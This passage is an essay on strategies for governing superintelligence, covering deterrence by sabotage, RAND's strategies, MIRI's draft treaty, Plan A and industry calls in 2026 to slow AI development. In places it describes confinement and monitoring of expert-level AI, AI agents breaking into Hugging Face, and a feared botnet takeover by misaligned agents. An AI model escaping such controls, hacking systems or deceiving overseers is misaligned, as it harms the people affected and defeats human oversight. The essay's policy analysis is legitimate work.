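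- Governments on all sides regard a bid for superintelligence as intolerable, and know that the others do too.
- A country that holds back can trust its rivals to leave it alone.
- An act of sabotage doesn't start a war.

The third condition is partly psychological. RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which participants advise a president during an imaginary AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants favoured more aggressive responses if they believed that whoever came first would gain a large advantage. A government that doesn't share this belief may carry on with a project that its rival considers an emergency.

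Sabotage is also a weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country would gain 100 if its attempt succeeded and lose 5 in wrecked equipment if it failed. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. To deter it, rivals must be almost certain of stopping every attempt, or else threaten something much worse than broken computers. Nuclear retaliation deters even when it is uncertain because the losses would be so large.

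Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the milder options to become less effective, because companies will guard their most valuable projects better and may use many AI systems to repair their software. If sabotage and hacking stop working, the only option left is a missile strike, and a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed it housed a secret project. They also point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let people build dangerous systems without a huge data centre, so deterrence can delay superintelligence but probably can't prevent it permanently. And a country that relies on AI to police its enemies will want systems that are good at gaining power over other people, which most alignment researchers would especially want to avoid training.

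They don't reject deterrence, because a race could lead to nuclear war as well. AI might find hidden submarines and missiles, which would make a surprise attack more tempting and leave leaders less time to think. They couldn't determine whether deterrence or a race was more dangerous. They cautiously conclude that deterrence deserves serious consideration if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe, or some country's decisive advantage, is close.

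*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, meaning a country's ability to survive a rival's breakthrough without matching or preventing it. In the game between two countries, resilience raises the payoff of 0 that a country gets when it holds back and its rival races. If that payoff rose above 1, holding back would be the better response to a racing rival. Resilience needs no inspections or threats, and a country can start on it alone. But it offers little protection if the rival's breakthrough is a misaligned superintelligence.

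AI 2040's *Plan A* takes the idea of mutual vulnerability much further. In its scenario, countries publish all AI research, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". They give up any national lead to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### RAND's seven strategies

In September 2026 RAND published a strategy called "Freedom of Action", which doesn't commit the United States to racing, deterrence or restraint (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose, so the government should act now to keep its options open. RAND recommends learning what AI systems at home and abroad can do, developing ways to verify agreements, modernising the security agencies, and preparing citizens and companies for disruption.

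RAND compares seven possible strategies. The last column of this table draws on the uncertainties that RAND thinks matter most:

| Strategy | What the United States would do | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others' | A decisive advantage that it can keep |
| Co-development | Build superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | Cooperation, and people being able to live safely alongside superintelligence |
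| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, deploy in phases and report incidents | People being able to live safely alongside advanced AI |
| Moratorium | Seek a verified worldwide halt above agreed thresholds | Countries being able to restrain themselves |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Being able to suppress those programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build self-sufficient settlements hardened against AI | A last resort, if prevention fails |
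| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid development to produce safety | Slow progress being more dangerous than AI itself |

Dominance and deterrence both involve stopping other countries by force if necessary. Under RAND's version of deterrence, unlike MAIM, the United States would obey the same ban on building superintelligence that it enforced on others, so it wouldn't need a superintelligence or the ability to align one. It would still need to find and destroy programmes in countries that could retaliate, some of them with nuclear weapons.

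Much of the list would be useful under any strategy. Better information about AI projects, for example, would help a government that wanted a treaty as well as one that wanted to bomb data centres. But keeping options open is also risky, because a rival can't tell which of these the government intends. If the United States builds up the means to suppress foreign AI without saying whether it will use them, China has a reason to move faster and hide more. Some options also disappear over time, because a moratorium is harder to negotiate once one side thinks it is about to win, and a country that has fallen behind can't achieve dominance.

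Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the American government is mostly following the acceleration strategy. He compares this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seat belts, headlights or brakes.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares a national bid for strategic advantage with joint development and a worldwide moratorium. It concludes that the national bid becomes more viable if superintelligence will come soon or alignment is moderately difficult, especially if cooperation looks unlikely. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, being first doesn't help, because the winner's system kills everyone, including its makers.

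People outside the winning country are also at risk. Governments normally put their own people first, but Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, another RAND paper, that they may do so only when choosing among strategies that don't expose anyone to catastrophic and irreversible harm. On that view, a country is wrong to start a race with a substantial chance of disaster, even if racing is its own best option.

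### One national project

A government that wanted a decisive lead might take over its AI companies' most advanced work, or forbid anyone else to do it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the United States could make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether it should have one. The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, though the extent of its powers is disputed.

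Above all, she recommends that the project be able to stop. Its leaders would set limits in advance and halt if a system crossed them. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause and would have protected ways to disagree. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to approve each important step, such as training a new model. For urgent warnings, she suggests a channel like the one American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

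One project instead of several would remove some competition. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that merging teams usually reduces the danger, but that the benefit is easy to lose. In its model, if everyone knows everyone's capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 67% chance of disaster. If they merge into two national projects and enmity doesn't change, the chance falls to 42%. But if the two governments dislike each other twice as much as the teams did, the chance returns to 67%.

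Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to decide from the beginning what it will do if it succeeds. She thinks the United States should use its advantage without violence, in a way that preserves its adversaries' sovereignty and doesn't provoke them to retaliate. She admits that this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy ahead of gaining the advantage. It is hard to see how a country could permanently prevent others from building superintelligence without their agreement and still leave their sovereignty intact, since deciding what to do with its own computers on its own territory is a fairly basic part of a government's sovereignty.

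### Power over everyone else

If a national project succeeded, its leaders would have power over everyone, including their own citizens. Alignment doesn't protect against this, because an AI that reliably does what its owners want is more useful to a tyrant than one that doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore list misuse of an aligned AGI as a separate catastrophe. They also mention the philosopher Will MacAskill's fear of a "mistopia", where people avoid disaster but lock in the wrong values and leave the world permanently worse than it could have been.

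The threat could come from inside the winning government. Someone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did most of that work, a small group controlling them would need far fewer people's consent. Some researchers now study how such a takeover might happen, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether deterrence by sabotage concentrates power and so makes a takeover more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to have detailed plans for dealing with an internal power grab, alongside its plans for dealing with theft and foreign attack.

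In 1946, while Baruch was negotiating with the Soviets, Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home, and in August it created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. That law worked because generals, scientists and presidents accepted it. An expert board could restrain an AGI project in the same way as long as the project's leaders still depended on people who would insist on following its decisions. The board's authority would matter most after the project had succeeded, but it would also be weakest then.

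Soares wanted whoever performed a pivotal act to hand over power afterwards, and he trusted that people able to solve alignment would do this. In a national project, those people would work for politicians and generals who had already sought and won power. Even if a president agreed with Soares about handing over power, a later president might not.

Handing over power would also take longer than he seems to have had in mind, because someone has to enforce a ban on superintelligence for as long as anyone could build it. The winning country could pass that job to an international body, much as Acheson and Lilienthal had proposed for uranium, but it would probably want to keep its own AI until the new body had proved itself. In 1946 the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should keep making atomic bombs during most of the transition to international control. Other countries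 could ask the same question about the winner's superintelligence, and they would be much less able to build their own than the Soviet Union was to build a bomb.

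## An international agreement to halt or slow development

Governments could agree to ban superintelligence before any of them has built it, so the ban wouldn't require the winner of a race to hand over its power. Such an agreement can count as a pivotal act in Arbital's sense even though no AI performs it, because the definition depends on how much an action improves humanity's prospects, not on who carries it out. The agreement would have to last until people found a way to remove the danger.

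Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts doesn't rule out an international agreement. He reasoned that if people could perform a sufficient act without AI, they could do it now. Governments more or less could carry out a treaty, since they already know roughly how to count chips and inspect buildings. They don't want to, and a smarter AI wouldn't necessarily change that.

### How MIRI came to favour a halt

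In 2017 MIRI still expected a careful project with a minimal aligned AGI to end the acute risk period. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan.

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which MIRI's new chief executive Malo Bourgon published in January 2024, dates the change of strategy to 2023. Bourgon explained that MIRI had put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop AGI from spreading because the difficulties of an international agreement had seemed so obvious. MIRI then became even more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in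 *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week.

Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him. If governments wouldn't agree to a moratorium, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose one later. A colleague disagreed in a note to the update, doubting that much regulation would come within one to three years and thinking MIRI could contribute more through research on safety standards.

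*April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced a new team for the technical side of regulation. A month later, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) said the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. MIRI still believed that somebody must end the acute risk period, but it had changed its mind about who might do so and whether they would need an AI.

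### The alternatives MIRI weighed

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four courses that the world might take. Both work on MIRI's governance team. They rated the danger in each case as follows:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
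| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They consider light regulation untenable because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies, and because companies may release dangerous models for anyone to download. They think threats of sabotage keep the peace only while countries can see and reach one another's projects. In their view, a national project has to avoid a war and a coup as well as a misaligned AI.

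The ratings are the judgement of two people who already favoured a halt. The top row seems to describe a halt that governments have achieved, and a country that tried for one and failed would end up in one of the other rows, perhaps with less time. Barnett and Scher do list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks. Their preference depends heavily on the first column, so somebody who expects alignment to be fairly easy could accept their reasoning and choose differently. The off switch is easier to defend, because even a government that sees no need to stop today might want to be able to stop later.

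### The draft agreement of November 2025

Six months later, the same team published the text of a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would join. They call their figures best guesses, which negotiators would revise.

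The main limits are on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |
| Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
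| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The top limit on training compute is lower than what developers were using at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could go on using those models under the agreement. The compute limit is a substitute for limiting what an AI can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training it.

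Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce limits on computation. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. The country would update the register at least every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so an owner just below the registration limit would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

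At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun samples of the declared work to check the results. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires far more traffic between chips than running a finished model, so a site with slow cables could still serve customers but couldn't easily train a large model. New chips are fairly easy to track from the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to make them.

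The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements in AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The small number of researchers makes this more feasible. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 research staff and think a few hundred of them matter most. They admit that a small group working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

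The agreement has no fixed end date and would last until alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years and governments had some protection against misuse. Countries could leave with a year's notice, but they would first have to give up their large clusters and chip-making equipment.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", described another route. The project's forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, present their recommendation as a story in which a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

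Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, explains how the plan works. In the late 2020s, several alarming advances convince an American president that events are out of control, and the president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts partly because it shares the worry and partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Each country then helps control the supply of new chips and trace the old ones. The chips go to licensed data centres where each side can audit the other. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

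From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts. They don't assume these systems are aligned. Guards search people for storage devices, the data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Enormous numbers of the expert-level systems then work on alignment.

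Open research would let outsiders judge how dangerous the systems are, and if many companies were as advanced as the leaders, it would be harder for one company or government to gain power over everyone else. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that the purposes of the extra decade are to align AI, spread its benefits and prevent concentrated power.

In the scenario that *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Such growth could upset the deal. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio between them would increase more than ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that all sides can inspect.

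| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Larger training runs and research towards more general AI | Uncontrolled self-improvement, and progress beyond top human experts |
| For how long | No end date, possibly decades | Until about 2040 |
| Research | Secret or banned where it would advance general AI | Public |
| Supply of AI chips | Governments may cap production | Grows, under joint control |
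| Who works on alignment | Mainly people | Mainly AI systems |

The two plans differ most in how they use the time. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has an AGI able to automate AI research, while Plan A depends on building and using such systems. Scher and colleagues call reliance on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, because an AI clever enough for the job may be too dangerous to use. Plan A expects careful confinement to work on an AI no cleverer than the best people, though not on a superintelligence. If it overestimates how well people can judge that AI's research, ten years of apparent progress could end with a system that everybody wrongly trusts.

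MIRI's draft gives less detail on what people would do during the halt. It leaves alignment, unemployment and the concentration of power to a later stage in which the world "directs capacity" to them. Bourgon's update is more specific, mentioning Yudkowsky and Soares's hope of enhancing human intelligence first. When a reader asked why the longer pause sketched alongside Plan A didn't include enhancement, one of the scenario's authors replied that it mattered less than its supporters thought and might speed up AI instead.

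### Whether hardware and software would both stop

MIRI's draft is meant to meet the condition Yudkowsky set in 2022, a severe halt to progress in both hardware and software. Plan A assumes that restraint only delays the danger, and aims to finish the work before the delay ends.

Software progress would be harder to control than hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three every year, much faster than the rate Ngo had quoted. If that continued, the requirement would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A training run small enough to need no approval could then produce a model as capable as one trained at the 10²⁴ limit today. If research restrictions cut the yearly factor to 1.5, this would take about 11 years, and at 1.2 it would take about 25. The coalition could keep lowering its limits,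 but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Averages also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the arithmetic required about sevenfold by itself, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The authors worry even more about an approach unlike deep learning that needs so few chips that inspecting data centres would not reveal it.

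A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Plan A would allow algorithmic progress to continue by making research public. He argued that most advances in AI came from researchers giving their ideas away, and he wanted to make it a serious crime to pass on advanced knowledge to people without security clearance. An author replied that Plan A does include measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments shared a secret method so efficient that each could run it without the other knowing. The first reader conceded that this would probably still end in extinction within three years, and that secrecy would only have delayed it.

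If Plan A's software restrictions succeed, they create a further weakness. AI would then progress mostly through added chips while governments hold algorithms back. One reader, who had at first thought an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough fairly harmless, noticed that it would have much more hardware to run on than if governments had limited chips instead. Another participant proposed the reverse, in which governments restrict chips heavily and let algorithms advance slowly, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years. Nobody in the discussion had a model that could decide between these versions.

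The idea that limiting hardware can hold back software has some support. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, preventing large experiments would slow algorithmic research too. The problem left under a ban would be the other 10%, which inspectors can't see.

MIRI's draft is also out of date. MIRI wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so countries could safely keep running them and inspectors would only need to look for training. Now that AI does so much of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, inspectors would also have to check what people use existing models for. MIRI had warned that this would be more intrusive and might become impossible.

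### Hidden chips and broken promises

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips by checking customer records and finding large data centres, which are hard to hide. It calculates that a country training an AI in secret on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

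Scher and colleagues argue that the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. By their figures, a secret site with 10,000 H100s, worth about $300 million at 2025 prices, could at full speed complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, and one a hundred times larger in about four months.

The same hidden site is more dangerous under a strict halt than under Plan A. If everyone else has stopped, the cheater only has to surpass models from 2025 or 2026. Under Plan A, the cheater would be competing with widespread AI systems as good as top human experts, which could help defend against whatever it built. But Plan A also leaves far more chips and far more capable models for a government to seize if the deal collapses.

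International agreements sometimes collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The risk of collapse is one reason Plan A has a deadline. A deal with a 6% chance of failing each year has about a 50% chance of lasting the 11 years Plan A needs. For the same odds, the 25-year halt that human enhancement might need would require an annual risk of only 2.7%.

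MIRI's draft tries to make withdrawal unattractive, but a government that had decided to race would have little reason to spend a year handing over its chips. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, but left them out to keep the draft simple. These include switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Destroying the chips would give the most warning, because a country that had to rebuild the industry might need ten years or more, but it would also take away AI services people already use.

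### The force behind the agreement

The draft explicitly allows countries to attack a project that appears to be building superintelligence. A member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre after trying sanctions and diplomacy, or sooner in an emergency. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The cited precedents include Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

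These rules cover countries that never signed. Yudkowsky had asked what violence the operators of Critch's emitters would use against governments that refused, and his own institute answered frankly three years later. The institute's scheme differs from burning every GPU in secret because the members agree on the rules beforehand and the targets can avoid attack by complying. But a country outside the agreement hasn't consented to it, and if that country has nuclear weapons, the members' promise not to retaliate doesn't protect them from it.

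The arrangements are weakest between the United States and China, where they matter most. The two countries form the council that runs the agreement, and it acts only by consensus. A surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the draft keeps the veto, and it lets each power rely on its own spies. It also lets a member attack without the council's permission, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. If one of the two leading powers cheated, the other would have to decide whether to strike a nuclear-armed rival, much as it would under mutual sabotage. The agreement would at least give it better information and more chances to settle the matter first.

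### Objections to stopping at all

The most common objection is that governments won't agree. Scher and colleagues accept that political support didn't exist when they wrote, and they propose starting with joint declarations and emergency hotlines and building up to limits on training. Plan A assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as one would expect. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A thread* thought much of the scenario was too strange to persuade politicians. Its defenders answer that governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever plan is available, so one should be ready. That is a reasonable argument for writing the plan, but it gives no reason to expect that a crisis would make wise leadership more likely.

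Others think a halt would do harm. When MIRI changed its strategy, one reader predicted that the new strategy would fail to influence politicians and would discourage people from doing technical research. *Introducing Plan A* supports some of the more general worry. It argues that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, since it leaves people poorer and sicker than they need to be, and it lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that AI might help address. It replies to people who want faster growth that Plan A would deliver more of it than they expect. MIRI can't give the same reply, because its draft gives up the benefits of more capable general AI for as long as the halt lasts, in return for a lower risk of losing everything.

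A halt could also last too long. Soares has said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and Bourgon worried that regulators would struggle to recognise when it was safe to continue. Under the draft, the United States and China must both agree to relax any restrictions, so either government could keep the halt in place indefinitely because it benefited or was cautious.

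Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that an oppressive state could use registers of chips and interviews with scientists. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and alignment succeeds. If superintelligence is still far off, the surveillance would begin immediately but the benefit would come much later. Plan A raises the same problem later on. Around 2040, governments would give aligned AI systems final control over nuclear weapons and similar powers, so that no human could use these powers for a coup, while people would continue to decide ordinary policy. Taking that control back would be very hard if the alignment proved imperfect.

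Some critics consider a halt unnecessary because people usually manage dangerous technology by building defences as it develops. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may have a lasting advantage with some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, and a temporary advantage with others. They also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop, because regulators demand strict precautions against far smaller risks in nuclear power. But a government would also need to know how far a halt would reduce that risk, and how much danger it would add through wars to enforce it or a rush to resume development if the agreement failed.

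### What governments had done by December 2026

At the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create within a year a worldwide framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

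Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that the next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify their risks. He pointed to two UN bodies that could help: a scientific panel that gives every country the same evidence and a forum where they can discuss how to govern AI. None of these reports mentions a limit on training or a halt. His proposals resemble the early stages of MIRI's path, in which countries exchange information and develop ways to check one another's claims.

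The summit's declaration mostly urged governments and investors to help poorer countries build up their AI capacity, and participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The two aims are compatible if inspectors have access to the regional pools, but governments that have only just obtained chips may not want to register them with a council of two superpowers.

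Neither plan can work without those superpowers. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on limits to AI control of nuclear weapons, a much narrower matter. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) noted that the agreement President Trump gathered company executives to sign in September 2026 relied mainly on self-regulation, and that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the American government use its talks on AI with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. These preparations would not commit either country to a halt. But the monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one or two years to develop, so governments that wanted the option of a deal before 2029 would need to start developing it by about the end of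 2027.

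## The companies' calls for a slowdown in September 2026

AI companies can slow down without a treaty. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, and by that evening the heads of several rival companies had publicly agreed. The following months were a test of Yudkowsky's claim that restraint by the strongest developers only postpones the danger.

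### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei thought that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast, unlike most in this debate, can be checked by September 2027.

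By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He was not asking for a halt. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study those behaviors. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In the card game, this is a delay that people use to make good outcomes more likely.

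His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, including access to its training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a suitable evaluator.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
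3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from confidential material, and may say when something important has been removed. Parekh also reports that, for the second step, Amodei preferred checkpoints based on what a model can do, because he thought companies could more easily get round limits on training compute. For instance, a model able to escape the software that normally confines it would need certified alignment properties before release. Of the possible agreements with China, he considered a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible, a speed limit on AI that improves AI barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

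Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but he has also said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. The second step therefore can't provide the time he wants unless China slows down too or the lead grows. He also called for tighter controls on chips to widen the lead.

### Allies and an opponent

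Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* (Gupta, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". Fist and Khan, of the think tank IFP, report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had already signed a letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

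Three days after the essay, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks to "prioritize safety". *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports no promise from him to train or release models more slowly.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the solution was much simpler. He said engineers shouldn't ship an AI model they can't make safe, just as they shouldn't ship a self-driving taxi they can't make safe. *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him as saying that chief executives have "agency" and that legal liability gives them every reason to use it. If companies can't even test their models without endangering the world, he added, "we have to shut the labs down".

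Huang is right that a company can hold back its own product, but it can't hold back anyone else's, and the July agents did their damage during a test, before there was any product to withhold. Closing every laboratory would take one or more willing governments. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. Nvidia sells chips to the companies in the race, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money.

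### Whether rivals may agree to wait

Competitors who agree to delay their models together may break American antitrust law, although each company can delay its own. Some of the legal experts Yildirim cites think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate, set up a standards body or issue a waiver.

Lehane didn't expect OpenAI to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines are allowed to share sensitive information about safety, and that the Obama administration had allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks. He and Amodei may both be right, because these precedents cover sharing information, while Amodei also wanted companies to agree on how fast to develop AI.

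At least one market leader says it would accept such an agreement. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in that position is waiting for a credible promise from its rivals, but antitrust law may stop them from making one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust action could deter cooperation even when it was clearly beneficial. In July 2026, two senators introduced a bill to give safety work some protection.

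The request for a waiver drew a lot of suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, called it "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the *Washington Monthly*, dismissed the request as a ruse.

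On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). If a court accepted this, a chief executive could get into legal trouble just for publicly agreeing with a competitor about safety.

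A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. But John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in September that passing any AI bill soon would be difficult.

### The suspicion of self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race whose pace he wanted to help set. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Other critics, quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, suspected that the big companies wanted to save money on research and keep smaller American rivals from catching up, or that they were exaggerating the recent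 break-ins.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. That is a fair answer for small companies, but a mid-sized company would lose its exemption just as it began to threaten the leaders.

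The suspicion also fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. A joint agreement among the leading companies, with standards they helped write, could protect all of them, but a delay that only Anthropic observes helps its competitors. Even if the motive is partly commercial, the warning may still be true.

Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

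### What the companies delayed

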